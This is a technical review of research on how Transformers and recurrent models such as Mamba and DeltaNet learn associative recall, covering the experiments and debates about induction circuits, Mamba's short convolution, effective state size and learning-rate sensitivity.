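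In the example A 2 C 3 F 9 D 1 C, a single attention layer can't tell that the 3 came after a C, which is why induction takes two layers. Sanford, Hsu and Telgarsky (2024), in *One-layer transformers fail to solve the induction heads task*, turn this into a proof. Suppose that Alice knows all the values in a list and Bob knows which key matches the query. The output of a one-layer attention head is a ratio of two sums over positions. Alice can compute the part of each sum that comes from the value tokens, and Bob can compute the part that comes from the key tokens. Alice therefore only has to send Bob her share of the sums, and Bob can work out the model's answer. As in the two-party proof for recurrent models, the message must be enough to recover any value in the list. For an input of n tokens, this requires

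h × m × p ≥ constant × n

where h is the number of heads, m is the width and p is the number of bits of precision. With two layers, the number of heads and the width can stay constant, and the precision has to grow only with the logarithm of n.

The theorem does not fully explain the failures in these experiments. Arora and colleagues used one head, so at width 256 and 16 bits of precision the left-hand side is 4,096. The 32 values in a list take up at most 416 bits, at 13 bits each. The comparison is rough because the proof leaves its constant unspecified, but a one-layer Transformer of this size may have room to store the whole list in its sums, a solution that training evidently does not find.

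Arora and colleagues also trained three-layer models and patched the sequence mixer's output at the query token, one layer at a time, to find which layer writes the answer. Mamba and Hyena mostly used the first layer, however many layers followed. Some Mamba models used the last layer, but no three-layer Mamba model used the middle one. Attention and Based mostly used the second layer, as two-step recall would predict, though the third also contributed somewhat in a few models.

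The extra layer made little difference to accuracy, except in Mamba, whose accuracy fell sharply at width 32. Arora and colleagues suspect that training went wrong there. A model with more layers should be able to do anything a shallower one can, so the drop is hard to attribute to the architecture's limits.

### How a single layer can do it

The patches show that Mamba's first layer retrieves the answer, but not how. Arora and colleagues could not intervene inside the sequence mixers, because the optimised code that runs them does not expose the intermediate steps.

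Koren, Ben-Kish and colleagues (2026), in *On the Recall Scaling Laws in Mamba*, worked out one way a model could solve AR. They simplified a single Mamba layer by removing its gates and nonlinear functions, so that nothing in the state fades. This leaves linear attention preceded by a convolution of width two. They then chose weights by hand that solve AR and checked whether training arrives at an equivalent solution.

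In the hand-made version, the convolution combines each token with the one before it, and the layer stores the current token under a code for the preceding token. In simplified notation, this is

Sₜ = Sₜ₋₁ + e(xₜ) c(xₜ₋₁)ᵀ, with readout Sₜ c(xₜ)

where xₜ is the token at position t, e(x) is the vector that represents a token as content, and c(x) is the code that represents it as an address. In the example, the layer adds e(3)c(C)ᵀ to its state at position 4. At position 9 the current token is C, so the layer reads with c(C). If the codes are nearly at right angles to each other, the readout is close to e(3).

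This layer links the C to the 3 at the value token, just as an induction circuit does, but the link exists only in the recurrent state, where patching between layers can't detect it. The two labels may therefore describe the same algorithm, with two steps that attention splits across two layers and Mamba performs in one.

Koren and colleagues found good evidence that the simplified model learns this method. They multiplied the trained matrices together to see how each stored token affects the output, since many different sets of weights perform the same computation and the trained weights need not match their own. The stored preceding token was matched against the query, the stored current token reached the output, and the other effects were close to zero. A trained model's state looked random, but when they projected it back onto the vocabulary, they got an approximate table of the keys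 and values in the input. They compare it to a hash table, a data structure that computes an item's storage address from its key.

For an unsimplified Mamba, the evidence is less direct. Koren and colleagues derived a formula for the accuracy of their one-layer model on AR:

accuracy ≈ Φ( √(ND / (F + N)) − √(2 ln V) )

Here D is the width, N is the number of state entries per channel, F is the number of pairs, V is the vocabulary size, and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, which rises from 0 to 1. The first square root grows with the strength of the right answer relative to the interference from other pairs. The second is the margin needed to beat every other token in the vocabulary. The full Mamba model followed the same curve on multi-query AR after Koren and colleagues adjusted one constant to fit. This suggests that it runs into the same kind of interference, but it could follow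 the curve for a different reason.

The formula also roughly predicts how well Mamba can do on the task of Arora and colleagues, with 32 pairs and 8,192 tokens. With 16 state entries per channel, Mamba's usual number, the predicted accuracy is about 65% at width 64 and nearly 100% at width 256. The trained models scored 96.25% with one layer and 91.25% with two. Koren and colleagues fitted their curve to the best of several random starts, because they wanted to measure what a model can store, not how reliably training gets there. At width 256, the errors are therefore more likely due to training than to capacity.

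Switching to induction would not give a recurrent model a Transformer's capacity advantage. Arora and colleagues describe direct retrieval as having asymptotically worse capacity than induction, citing Jelassi and colleagues' comparison of Transformers with SSMs. But the counting bound applies to any fixed-size state, including that of Based, whichever mechanism the model uses, and Koren and colleagues prove that their one-layer method already comes within a constant factor of that bound.

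### Associative Treecall

In ordinary AR, the value always comes right after the key, so a model can link them by position alone. Language is rarely this regular. Someone who reads "John had chicken and Mary had pork" can say who ate the chicken, and still could if the text said "John had decided to have some chicken." Arora and colleagues designed Associative Treecall (ATR) to test links like this, where the value need not directly follow the key.

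ATR generates its inputs from a probabilistic context-free grammar, a set of rules that replace one symbol with a sequence of others, each with a certain probability. In the following small grammar (an illustration, much simpler than the real ones), capital letters stand for symbols that still have to be replaced:

S → X g Y a

X → c d

Y → b

Starting from S, these rules produce the string c d g b a. The last symbol of each rule is the parent of the others. If one of the others is a capital letter, the last symbol of its own replacement counts as the child. So d is the parent of c, and a is the parent of d, g and b. The model is queried with a child and has to give its parent, so the child is the key and the parent is the value. A model that always answered with the next token would be right about c and b but wrong about d and g.

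The experiments used grammars with 20 or 8,192 final symbols and rules of up to 5 or 10 symbols. Longer rules allow greater and more variable distances between child and parent.

Attention, Based and Mamba again did best, but this time Mamba was often ahead. With 20 symbols, it matched or beat every other architecture at every width. With the longer rules, it scored 92.19% at width 256, compared with 80.94% for attention. Attention had a slight lead only with 8,192 symbols and at widths of 64 or less. Mamba's performance is surprising because its short convolution spans only four tokens, and longer rules often place the parent further away.

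The mechanisms stayed largely the same. Attention, Based and BaseConv mainly used induction, storing the link at the parent, while Mamba, H3 and Hyena retrieved directly. However, the direct-retrieval models were less consistent about where they retrieved. With 8,192 symbols they tended to use the second layer, and with 20 they used a mixture of both layers. Attention's first layer has to identify which earlier symbols belong to a given parent here, so the first step of induction can be more general than copying the preceding token.

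High scores on ATR are harder to interpret than high scores on AR, because a single grammar generates all the inputs in a given setting. Some parents are more likely than others for a given child, and a model can learn these tendencies and guess the parent without using the rest of the string. One-layer attention fails at AR but scored 74.69% on ATR with 20 symbols and the shorter rules, compared with 96.25% for two layers. Much of the one-layer score probably comes from the grammar's regularities. In another variant, the model had to name a symbol's rightmost sibling. Almost every architecture scored above 80%, so Arora and colleagues decided that this variant was too easy to tell the architectures apart.

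### Whether induction generalises better

Mamba's lead on ATR might therefore come from better memory for the grammar rather than better retrieval. To test this, Arora and colleagues used the setting with 20 symbols and the shorter rules. They trained the models on 80% of the possible query-answer pairs and never used the other 20% as question and answer during training. A model that had only learned which parent usually goes with which child would do badly on the held-out pairs, while one that finds the parent in the string should still be able to answer them.

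Every architecture did much worse on held-out pairs than on familiar ones. Attention at width 256 scored 95.62% on familiar pairs and 68.12% on held-out ones, so even attention, which used the standard mechanism, relied heavily on what it had memorised. Mamba relied on memorisation more than the others, as its accuracy on familiar pairs was unusually high for its accuracy on held-out ones, but it still generalised to a fair extent.

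Models that used induction did not consistently generalise better than those that used direct retrieval. H3, a direct-retrieval model with poor accuracy on familiar pairs, generalised almost as well as attention and beat Mamba on held-out pairs at three of the five widths. BaseConv, which uses induction, barely generalised. When Arora and colleagues repeated the patches on held-out pairs, they mostly found the same mechanisms as on familiar pairs. The exception was BaseConv, where the value token mattered much less on held-out pairs.

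This complicates one of the study's starting points, that language models should solve AR by induction. Arora and colleagues propose checking for induction as part of evaluating an architecture. On AR the advice looks sound, since the two best architectures use induction. But knowing that a model uses direct retrieval reveals little about how well it will do. Among the models that use it, Mamba scores about 90%, DeltaNet 85% and Hyena 30%, while H3 fails. Something else must explain these large differences, and for Mamba, Arora and colleagues point to the short convolution.

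It is also uncertain whether the same division holds outside these small models. Arora and colleagues tested only synthetic tasks, and results from pretrained Mamba models are not all consistent with their account. An evaluation that marked models down for lacking induction would have penalised Mamba on ATR, where it scored highest, and credited BaseConv for a mechanism that hardly worked on new pairs.

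## The short convolution in Mamba

Mamba's short convolution could let a layer detect that the 3 came right after the C, but experiments have given conflicting results on whether Mamba needs it. When Arora and colleagues trained Mamba on AR without the convolution, it failed, and they credited the convolution with Mamba's success. When Okpekpe and Orvieto removed it on multi-query AR, accuracy fell only from 99% to 98%.

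### Retraining without the convolution

Arora and colleagues trained new Mamba models with convolutions of different widths, or with none. The models failed with no convolution or with a width of 1, and succeeded with a width of 2 or more.

A filter of width 1 multiplies each dimension of the current token's vector by a learned weight and adds nothing from other positions. A model with this filter still has the convolution and its parameters, so its failure shows that the convolution matters because it gives access to earlier tokens. A filter of width 2 adds only the previous token, which is enough for AR because the key always comes right before its value.

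But the convolution can't be the whole reason for Mamba's lead over other SSMs, because H3 and Hyena also have short convolutions and do badly on the same task.

### From direct retrieval to induction

Patching between layers had shown that Mamba's first layer moves the answer to the query token. In the second version of their study, Arora and colleagues therefore classified Mamba as doing direct retrieval, which they took to involve no association step. At that point they could intervene only on a sequence mixer's inputs and outputs. In the third version, they also intervened inside Mamba's first layer.

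In the runs that performed at all, Arora and colleagues found that the short convolution moved the key's information mostly to the next key token. In A 2 C 3 F 9 D 1 C, information about the first C moves to the F, in position 5. With a width of four, the filtered vector there combines the 2, the C, the 3 and the F, so the layer has both the key C and its value 3 when it processes the F. They call this unusual but argue that it still fits a two-stage definition of induction, and in the third version they say that Mamba performs induction as well.

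The next key token, F, can't be essential to the mechanism, because a filter of width 2 at that position covers only the 3 and the F. A model with that filter must link the C and the 3 at another position, most simply at the 3 itself.

Mamba's new label depends on both a new finding and a wider definition of induction. The earlier measurements did not change, but the new interventions add an account of what happens before the answer reaches the query token. In the second version, induction meant storing the association at the value token, and the test was a patch at that token on the way into the second layer. Mamba links the key and value at a different token and inside the first layer, so it would have failed that test. It qualifies only under the wider definition, in which the key and value first come together somewhere and the model later retrieves the answer from there.

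The third version applies the wider definition inconsistently. Its discussion of Associative Treecall still describes SSMs such as Mamba as performing direct retrieval "as on AR", and an appendix describes one-layer models the same way. The two descriptions are compatible if direct retrieval refers to what is visible between layers and induction refers to the steps of the computation, as in the one-layer solution that Koren and colleagues built by hand. On that reading, the direct-retrieval label for H3 and Hyena is also provisional, because their short convolutions could link keys and values without the link being visible between layers.

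### Associative Treecall without a convolution

In Associative Treecall, the answer may be too far away for Mamba's four-token convolution to reach. Arora and colleagues repeated the retraining experiment in the setting with 20 symbols and the shorter rules, and this time Mamba learned the task without its convolution. At width 256, it scored 93.4%, compared with 92.2% for Based and 89.7% for BaseConv. Mamba still did better with the convolution.

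The mechanism also changed in models with no convolution or a filter of width 1. Patching the value token at the second layer's input restored most of the lost performance. These models use two-layer induction, as attention models do. The first layer's recurrent state presumably acts as a previous-token head, since the state at the parent's position contains some information about the symbols before it.

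This result makes the failure on AR harder to explain. A two-layer Mamba without a convolution evidently has the components for induction, and the link in AR is simpler because it is always one token back. But the two experiments differ in other ways. The AR vocabulary has 8,192 tokens, so the first layer must distinguish far more symbols as it carries them forward. The models made 32 passes through the training data on Associative Treecall and 16 on AR. The grammar's regularities also let a model get many answers right before it can retrieve anything, which may help training get started. In AR every pairing is equally likely, so learning only half of the mechanism brings no improvement. Arora and colleagues did not test these explanations separately.

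For the same reason, the 93.4% probably overstates how well the model retrieves.

### One-layer models with and without a convolution

Okpekpe and Orvieto worked in both directions on multi-query AR. They removed parts from a one-layer Mamba and gave a one-layer Transformer a convolution.

| One-layer model | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Mamba | 99% |
| Mamba without convolution | 98% |
| Mamba without output gating | 98% |
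| Mamba's recurrence and a feed-forward network only | 98% |
| Attention | 2% |
| Attention with convolution on queries, keys and values | 99% |
| Attention with convolution on keys only | 99% |
| Attention with convolution on values only | 99% |
| Attention with convolution on queries only | 2% |

The result for keys confirms what Olsson and colleagues found with their smeared key. A convolution on the queries doesn't help, because it adds the 1 to the query vector at position 9, while the key vector at position 4 still contains no information about the C.

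It is less obvious why a convolution on the values should be enough. The query token can match the C at position 3, but a filter that only looks back puts the preceding 2 into the value vector there, not the 3 that follows. The model could form a joint code for C and 3 at position 4, add up such codes from all positions and use the feed-forward network to pick out the right one. If the filter also looked forward, the value vector at position 3 would contain the 3 and the result would be trivial. Okpekpe and Orvieto report the finding without explaining it.

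The attention experiments show that a convolution can provide the link in a layer that has no other way to form it, but not that Mamba gets its link from the convolution. The top half of the table suggests that Mamba has an alternative. Okpekpe and Orvieto conclude that Mamba's ability comes from the recurrence itself.

It is unclear how one recurrent layer could link two tokens without a filter, since each write depends only on the current token. However, each new token also fades the existing state, so the strength of a trace indicates how long ago its token arrived. The state entries in the original Mamba fade at different rates, which makes this timing information richer. A feed-forward network might use it to work out that the 3 arrived one step after the C. This is a conjecture, because none of these studies patched the internals of a convolution-free Mamba that solves AR in one layer.

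The 98% is also hard to interpret because Okpekpe and Orvieto do not give the width or the number of pairs for these models. Elsewhere in the paper, widths range from 64 to 2,048 and lists from 4 to 64 pairs. Recalling 4 pairs at a width of 2,048 would be a much weaker result than recalling 64 pairs at a width of 64.

### A comparison at a fixed state size

In *Anatomy of Associative Recall in Fixed-State Recurrences*, Boesch and Wee (2026) held memory constant and changed one ingredient at a time. Their models have one layer, a width of 32, about 29,000 parameters and a recurrent state of 1,024 numbers. They describe the results as preliminary, and the paper has not been peer reviewed.

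Boesch and Wee compared two ways of updating the state. Delta-rule cells use DeltaNet's self-correcting write. In a diagonal cell, as in Mamba-2, each entry of the state fades and receives new input. Gated DeltaNet adds fading to DeltaNet. RWKV-7 is another recurrent architecture with a delta-like term, and they also tested it with that term switched off, which makes it diagonal. The table gives average recall on lists of 32 pairs. A model that outputs a random value from the list would score about 0.07.

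| Cell | Without convolution | With convolution |
|---|---|---|
| Gated DeltaNet (delta rule) | 0.518 | 0.983 |
| RWKV-7 (delta rule) | 0.653 | 0.992 |
| RWKV-7, delta term off (diagonal) | 0.390 | 0.958 |
| Mamba-2, own implementation (diagonal) | 0.151 | 0.592 |

The convolution improves every cell by far more than the update rule does. In RWKV-7, the delta term adds 0.26 without a convolution and 0.03 with one. If a study compares Mamba with its convolution to another recurrent model without one, much of the difference may therefore come from the convolution, and the result would be weak evidence about the recurrences.

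To check that the models were using the pairs, Boesch and Wee reassigned the values in test lists to different keys and counted how often the models still gave the old value. In their main runs this happened at close to chance level, so the models were following the new pairings.

These figures come from a single learning rate. Boesch and Wee then trained the convolution-free cells at three rates, from 0.0003 to 0.003, with five random starts each. Gated DeltaNet rose to 0.870 at the highest rate, while Mamba-2 reached only 0.172. Gated DeltaNet scored 0.999 with its convolution and the same tuning, so the benefit of the convolution shrinks from 0.47 to 0.13. The benefit for Mamba-2 stays above 0.4.

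The update rules may explain this difference. When the 3 arrives in a delta-rule cell, the layer writes the new value vector minus whatever the state returns for the 3's key vector. If that key vector overlaps with the C's, the result depends on what was stored for the C, so the two tokens interact without a filter. In a diagonal cell, the layer writes the same thing for the 3 whatever came before, and the two tokens are connected only through the fading of the state. In Mamba-2, all state entries in a head fade at the same rate, so they carry less timing information than in the original Mamba.

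The convolution has a large effect in these experiments partly because the models are small. With 8 pairs, all the convolution-free cells scored 1.000 except Mamba-2, which scored 0.582. Boesch and Wee report that every cell solved every list length at width 128. Okpekpe and Orvieto's 98% would therefore be unsurprising if it came from a wide model.

The format of the task may also favour the convolution. Arora and colleagues have the model answer at the query token, while Boesch and Wee put a mask in the answer's place and have the model fill it in. The mask holds no information about which key to look up, so a single layer has to bring the query key forward as well as link the pairs, and a convolution helps with both.

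Boesch and Wee's version of Mamba-2 trains less well than the official one, which scored 0.884 with the same state size, and 0.955 after tuning in a later session. The comparison with and without a convolution did not include the official version, so the jump from 0.151 to 0.592 may not carry over to it exactly. The comparison also doesn't hold memory exactly constant. Boesch and Wee count the convolution as adding no recurrent state, but to generate text one token at a time, a width-four filter has to keep its last three inputs. The delta-rule cell filters three vectors of 32 numbers each, so it has to keep 288 extra numbers. This buffer is more than a quarter of the nominal state, but it can't hold 32 pairs, so it doesn't explain the improvement.

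### How much of its state a model uses

A model that fails without a convolution might be unable to link keys with values, or it might be making poor use of its memory. Parnichkun, Tumma and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying Memory Utilization with Effective State-Size*, developed a measure of the second problem. For a given input, the outputs of a recurrent layer can take the form y = Tu, where u holds the inputs and the entry Tᵢⱼ is the weight with which position j affects position i. The effective state size at position i is the rank of one block of this matrix:

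ESSᵢ = rank(Hᵢ), where Hᵢ contains the weights from all positions before i to position i and all later ones

The rank is the number of independent ways past inputs can affect later outputs. No recurrence with a smaller state could compute the same outputs. When the weights depend on the input, as in Mamba, the rank is only a lower limit on the state size a recurrence needs.

Exact rank counts even negligible effects, so Parnichkun and colleagues mostly use a smoothed version:

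ESSᵢ = exp(−Σ pₘ log pₘ)

The pₘ are the singular values of Hᵢ, which measure the strength of each independent effect, scaled to add up to one. Two effects of equal strength give a value of 2. If one of the two accounts for 99% of the total strength, the value is about 1.06.

Effective state size per pair predicted accuracy much better than nominal state size per pair across four kinds of attention and linear attention on multi-query AR. The measure also separates two kinds of failure. In state saturation, the model fails despite using nearly all of its state, so it needs more memory. In state collapse, the model leaves most of a large enough state unused, so adding memory alone won't help.

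Parnichkun and colleagues then removed the convolution from Mamba and placed two of the modified blocks between feed-forward networks. Accuracy on multi-query AR was close to zero at every nominal state size from 16 to 256. When they fed random noise to the untrained layers, effective state size grew little as nominal state size increased, and sometimes shrank.

They traced this to the starting values of A, which sets how fast each state entry decays. Mamba initialises the entries with decay rates of 1, 2, 3 and so on, so entry m keeps a fraction exp(−mΔ) of its content at each step. If Δ is 0.1, the first entry keeps 90%, the sixteenth keeps 20% and the 256th keeps practically nothing. Each added entry therefore decays faster than the last and adds less memory.

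To test the explanation, they gave Mamba's decay rule to gated linear attention, a relative of Mamba that had learned the task without a convolution. The resulting cell failed, as Mamba had. They then slowed the decay by dividing all the rates by a larger constant, without changing the nominal state size or adding a convolution. Both the cell's initial effective state size and its final accuracy rose.

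The experiment shows that slower decay can help a convolution-free model learn recall, at least in this cell. Parnichkun and colleagues did not report the same improvement in Mamba itself. Fast decay also can't fully explain why Mamba fails without a convolution, since Mamba with a convolution starts from the same decay values and learns the task. One possibility is that a layer without a convolution has to use its state both to link neighbouring tokens and to store the pairs for later, while in a layer with one, the convolution does the linking.

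A high effective state size does not guarantee good recall either. Parnichkun and colleagues trained four language models with a billion parameters each. Linear attention, which had used its state well on the synthetic task, was the worst at completing repeated two-token sequences in real text. The more a model's effective state size changed at separators between texts, the better the model did on this test. The size did not visibly change in linear attention, and it changed most in ordinary attention.

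### Which results conflict

The four studies that trained Mamba without its convolution on some form of AR differ in many respects.

| Study | Mamba version | Layers | Queries per input | Accuracy without convolution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arora and colleagues | original | 2 | one | fails |
| Okpekpe and Orvieto | original | 1 | one per pair | 98% |
| Parnichkun and colleagues | original | 2 | several | about 0% |
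| Boesch and Wee | Mamba-2 | 1 | several | 15–17% |

Boesch and Wee's low score is compatible with Okpekpe and Orvieto's high one. The low score comes from a different version of Mamba with a very small state, and Boesch and Wee's results show that the convolution matters less in larger models.

Okpekpe and Orvieto's results are harder to reconcile with those of Parnichkun and colleagues. Both groups used the original Mamba's recurrence with feed-forward networks on multi-query AR, and the models that failed had an extra layer, which should have made the task easier. The difference must come from details of the task or the training. Okpekpe and Orvieto found that even an intact Mamba learns only within a narrow range of learning rates, so a near-zero score alone is weak evidence that a model can't do the task.

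This objection also applies to Arora and colleagues' failure. Their learning rates spanned a factor of 1,000, but with about 200 models per experiment, they can have tried only six or seven rates for each architecture and width. Adjacent rates would then be about a factor of three apart, and a convolution-free Mamba might work only at a rate between those they tried. Model size is a less likely explanation, because they tested widths up to 256. However, their Mamba lacked the separate feed-forward networks that Okpekpe and Orvieto included.

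The models also trained on very different numbers of answers. Arora and colleagues asked one question per input, so each model trained on about 1.6 million answers. Okpekpe and Orvieto made 50 passes through 100,000 inputs and asked about every pair, which comes to 20 million answers with 4 pairs per input and 320 million with 64. A Mamba without the convolution might learn AR so slowly that the number of answers determines whether it succeeds.

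If the 98% result holds up, the convolution is not necessary for recall in Mamba. One success without it is enough to show this, and the failures show only that those particular training runs found no solution. The interventions inside the layer still indicate that trained Mamba models use the convolution when they have it, and it still makes recall much easier for small models.

A direct test would train the original Mamba on the same lists of 32 pairs, once with a single query and once with many, keeping the total number of training answers equal. It would compare models with no convolution and with filters of width 1, 2 and 4, in one and two layers, at several model widths and on a fine grid of learning rates. Each setting would need many random starts, because Boesch and Wee's Mamba-2 with a convolution scored anywhere from 0.196 to 0.884 depending on the start. If the convolution-free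 models caught up once they had seen enough answers, the convolution would mainly be an aid to training. If they failed only with two layers, that would suggest depth was the cause, and if they failed only with one query, that would suggest the task was. Patching any convolution-free model that succeeded could then show where it links the C to the 3.

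## Whether recurrent models cannot recall or fail to learn to

A recurrent model may fail at recall because no setting of the architecture's weights solves the task, because such weights exist but training rarely finds them, or because its own training run missed a solution that another run of the same training would have found.

One successful training run is enough to show that an architecture can solve a recall task, but showing that it cannot requires a proof, such as the counting bound on a fixed state. To find out how often training succeeds, researchers must count successes across many learning rates and random initializations. Patching or probing a trained model shows what that particular model does.

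### Learning-rate windows

Okpekpe and Orvieto did more than 3,000 training runs, using about 20,000 GPU-hours, to see how much of the recall gap comes from training. They varied the learning rate, which sets how far each update moves the weights, and used multi-query AR inputs of 64 to 512 tokens.

Two-layer Transformers solved the task over a wide range of learning rates, while Mamba and Hyena scored close to zero at most rates and close to perfect at a few. The rates that Simran Arora and colleagues tried in *Zoology* were too far apart to include those few. Okpekpe and Orvieto reran the original code with the original rates, then with a finer grid. The finer grid helped recurrent models in general and Mamba most of all. Mamba could now solve the task on inputs much longer than its width. Earlier work had argued that recurrent models need a width roughly equal to the input length, but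 for Mamba that rule seems to have come from coarse tuning.

Okpekpe and Orvieto conclude that SSMs differ from Transformers mainly in how they train, and much less in what they can express. Their successful runs show that Mamba can perform recall on lists like the ones they tested. The runs can't establish this for inputs that exceed the capacity of Mamba's state, and Okpekpe and Orvieto accept that this capacity is limited.

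The narrow window of learning rates may not be a general property of SSMs either. In *The Effect of Layer Ordering in Hybrid Architectures*, Cooper, Ma and colleagues (2026) found that pure SSMs were resilient to the choice of learning rate in their sweeps, while some other architectures made mostly of SSM layers learned only within a very narrow range.

The range of learning rates that work depends partly on the difficulty of the task. Aquino-Michaels (2026), in *The Orthogonalized Read Is a Removable Training Scaffold for Recurrent Memory*, trained a small mLSTM, a recurrent model with a matrix as its state, on AR with noise tokens between the pairs. With a vocabulary of 80 tokens, the model learned at two of the three learning rates he tried. With 88 tokens it learned at one, and with 96 the best rate succeeded in only 3 of 8 runs. The best rate also depended on the batch size, the number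 of inputs used for each update. A grid of learning rates that is fine enough for an easy task can therefore miss every rate that works on a harder one.

In these runs, accuracy stayed near 3% for hundreds or thousands of updates before jumping above 90%, or it never rose at all. When Aquino-Michaels lowered the learning rate gradually over 2,000 updates, 3 of 16 runs succeeded. When he spread the same decline over 4,000 updates, 11 of the 16 had succeeded by update 2,000, with the same amount of computation. Some of the original runs had therefore failed because their learning rate fell too low before accuracy could jump.

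### Width, depth and copying

Comparisons between architectures often match parameter counts. At the same width, a Mamba layer has about half as many parameters as a Transformer layer, so the obvious way to match them is to give Mamba twice as many layers. Okpekpe and Orvieto tested this setup on the copying task of Jelassi and colleagues, and Mamba again learned only within a narrow range of learning rates.

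| Architecture | Layers | Width | Parameters | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attention | 12 | 1,024 | 150 million | 100% |
| Mamba | 12 | 1,024 | 80 million | 0% |
| Mamba | 24 | 1,024 | 150 million | 16% |
| Mamba | 12 | 1,408 | 150 million | 100% |

The two larger Mamba models have the same number of parameters, but only the wide one copies. Total memory can't explain the difference, because the 24-layer model has about 45% more state than the wide one. This estimate follows from Mamba's state growing with the number of layers times the width, and is not in the paper.

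The 24-layer shape can also learn to copy. Trockman, Harutyunyan and colleagues (2024), in *Mimetic Initialization Helps State Space Models Learn to Recall*, describe it as the shape that Jelassi and colleagues used, and those models learned to copy after enough examples. The 16% is therefore more likely a failure of training.

*On the Role of Depth in the Expressivity of RNNs* (2026) proves that extra layers increase the memory capacity of linear recurrent networks. In its experiments, depth generally improved performance, by an amount that depended on the task. On multi-query AR, however, Okpekpe and Orvieto saw no benefit from more than two layers, while greater width consistently helped the recurrent models. Some of the benefit of width may come from greater capacity rather than easier training.

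### Vanishing gradients

Okpekpe and Orvieto suspect an old problem of recurrent networks, the vanishing gradient. The gradient measures how much a small change in each weight would change the error, and training uses it to update the weights. In Mamba, the influence of token j on the output at a later position i depends on the product

Cᵢᵀ Aᵢ Aᵢ₋₁ … Aⱼ₊₁ Bⱼ

The gradient for what the layer wrote at token j contains the same chain of A's. If each one is 0.9, a distance of 100 tokens multiplies the gradient by 0.9¹⁰⁰, or about 0.00003, so training gets almost no signal that storing the pair would have helped. Training can reinforce storing the pair only once the layer preserves it, but preserving it barely reduces the loss until the layer stores something useful.

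*Learnability Window in Gated Recurrent Neural Networks* (2025) develops a related theory, in which effective learning rates and noise together limit the distance over which a gated network can learn.

DeltaNet avoids the automatic fading. Multiplying out its self-correcting write gives

Sₜ = Sₜ₋₁(I − kₜkₜᵀ) + vₜkₜᵀ

where I is the identity matrix. For a key vector of length one, the bracket erases what the state holds in the direction of kₜ and leaves everything at right angles to it unchanged. If the key vectors for C and F are at right angles, storing 9 under F leaves the 3 under C fully intact. The gradient also passes through undiminished. In the tests of Okpekpe and Orvieto, Mamba-2 trained slightly more stably than Mamba, and only DeltaNet was as stable as a Transformer.

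They did not test the fading separately from other differences, and they note that a larger state may also help stability. Boesch and Wee did compare DeltaNet with and without an added fading gate, in 20 runs each on lists of 32 pairs, with no short convolution. Average recall was similar, at 0.518 with fading and 0.561 without. But individual runs ranged from 0.30 to 0.80 with fading and from 0.09 to 0.93 without it, so removing the gate made training less predictable. The distances in these lists are short, so this is weak evidence about long inputs.

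### Fixes from 2024

Trockman and colleagues had already tested the role of fading by changing only a model's starting weights. A small Mamba had failed to copy 50-character strings, and they noticed that its layers drew mostly on recent input. They set the starting weights so that Aₜ began close to one, which makes the layer resemble linear attention with no fading. They also tried three other changes, such as starting with similar weights for writing and reading so that a stored token would match a later copy of itself.

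They tested all 16 combinations of these changes, with ten random starts each. In the original Mamba, only the slower fading had a significant effect, while Mamba-2 also benefited from some of the others. Mamba-2 with a state dimension of 32 and the new starting weights copied about as well as the default version with 512. On multi-query AR, the default models failed at inputs of about 900 tokens, and the new starting weights raised that limit to 1,800 or more.

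The architecture was the same throughout, so the default models' failures at those lengths do not show a limit on what it can represent. However, Trockman and colleagues tried only three learning rates, and some of the default models might have succeeded at another. The new starting weights also did not let Mamba copy strings much longer than those in training. Parnichkun and colleagues later found that slower initial decay improved recall in a relative of Mamba, which also supports the explanation that these models fail to learn recall rather than being incapable of it.

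Blouir, Smith and colleagues (2024) argued in *Birdie* that ordinary training gives an SSM little practice at retrieving from far back, because a model can usually predict the next token from nearby text. They therefore trained models of 1.4 billion parameters on a mixture of tasks that included copying passages, restoring shuffled text and finding marked spans, and used an automatic controller to adjust the mixture during training. In the full method, half of the layers could also read the prompt in both directions.

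They then briefly fine-tuned all the models on phone books and tested them on books with 750 to 800 entries. Hawk, a recurrent language model, did poorly after next-token training even when it had to find only one number. The recurrent models trained with the new method found the number in all 1,024 test phone books when asked for only one. Their accuracy fell as they were asked for more numbers, up to 32, while the Transformers stayed accurate.

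The next table shows how often a model's response contained the correct answer to questions about Wikipedia passages.

| Model | Next-token training | New objectives, one direction | Full method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hawk | 16.6% | 27.2% | 55.8% |
| Transformer | 63.6% | – | 76.1% |

The gap shrank from 47 percentage points to 20, but the new objectives alone account for only part of Hawk's improvement. Another part comes from reading in both directions, which changes how the model computes its answer and so is not purely a change in training.

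Blouir and colleagues did not establish whether the same training would fix recall in a larger model already trained on ordinary text. They tried adding the new objectives as a second training stage for their own 1.4-billion-parameter models, but this did not work.

### Four pairs among distractors

In their preliminary, unreviewed paper, Boesch and Wee also isolated one factor in training, the distance between a pair and its query. Each input was 64, 128 or 256 tokens long and consisted of 4 pairs, then distractor tokens, then a query. The two-layer models included three kinds of recurrent cell: Gated DeltaNet with a short convolution, Boesch and Wee's own version of Mamba-2, and RWKV-7.

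All 45 recurrent runs scored between 0.014 and 0.023, close to the chance level of about 0.019. All 15 attention runs were perfect. In the earlier experiments, only the Gated DeltaNet cell had recalled lists of 32 pairs almost perfectly, but the other two recurrent cells had recalled lists of 8 perfectly, so the 4 pairs used here should have fitted in the memory of all three.

Boesch and Wee argue that fading can't be the cause either, because accuracy did not decline with length. This is not a strong argument, since a model that is already at chance with 64 tokens can't get worse with 256. Better evidence comes from changing the training while keeping the architecture fixed.

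The new training varied the distance between the list and the query at random, from zero to the full distance, while the test still used only the full distance. At a length of 64 tokens, the Gated DeltaNet cell's accuracy rose from 0.021 to 1.000. This version of the cell reads the input in both directions, unlike an ordinary language model, so Boesch and Wee also trained a version that reads only forwards. The table counts runs that scored above 0.8.

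| Distances in training | Queries per input | Reading direction | Successful runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| full only | 4 | both | 1 of 10 |
| varied | 1 | both | 7 of 10 |
| varied | 4 | both | 6 of 10 |
| varied | 4 | forwards | 5 of 10 |

Boesch and Wee attribute the original failure partly to sparse supervision: one answer per input gives the model too little to learn from. Their own results count against this, because training with four queries per input at a fixed distance succeeded only once, while training at shorter distances helped.

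Transformers sometimes failed in this way too. When the distance varied in training, a Transformer with rotary position encoding, which represents relative distances, succeeded in 6 of 10 runs. One that learned a separate vector for each absolute position failed in all 5 runs.

Longer inputs needed a more careful training schedule. At 256 tokens, Boesch and Wee made the task harder by having distractors reuse the listed keys with new values. Training on random distances failed in all 9 runs, while a schedule that steadily raised the maximum distance succeeded in 4 of 5. At 512 tokens, the same schedule failed in all 6 runs. When they instead raised the maximum only while the model's accuracy stayed above 0.6, all 6 runs succeeded. Without this last experiment, the failures at 512 tokens could easily have been mistaken for a limit of the architecture.

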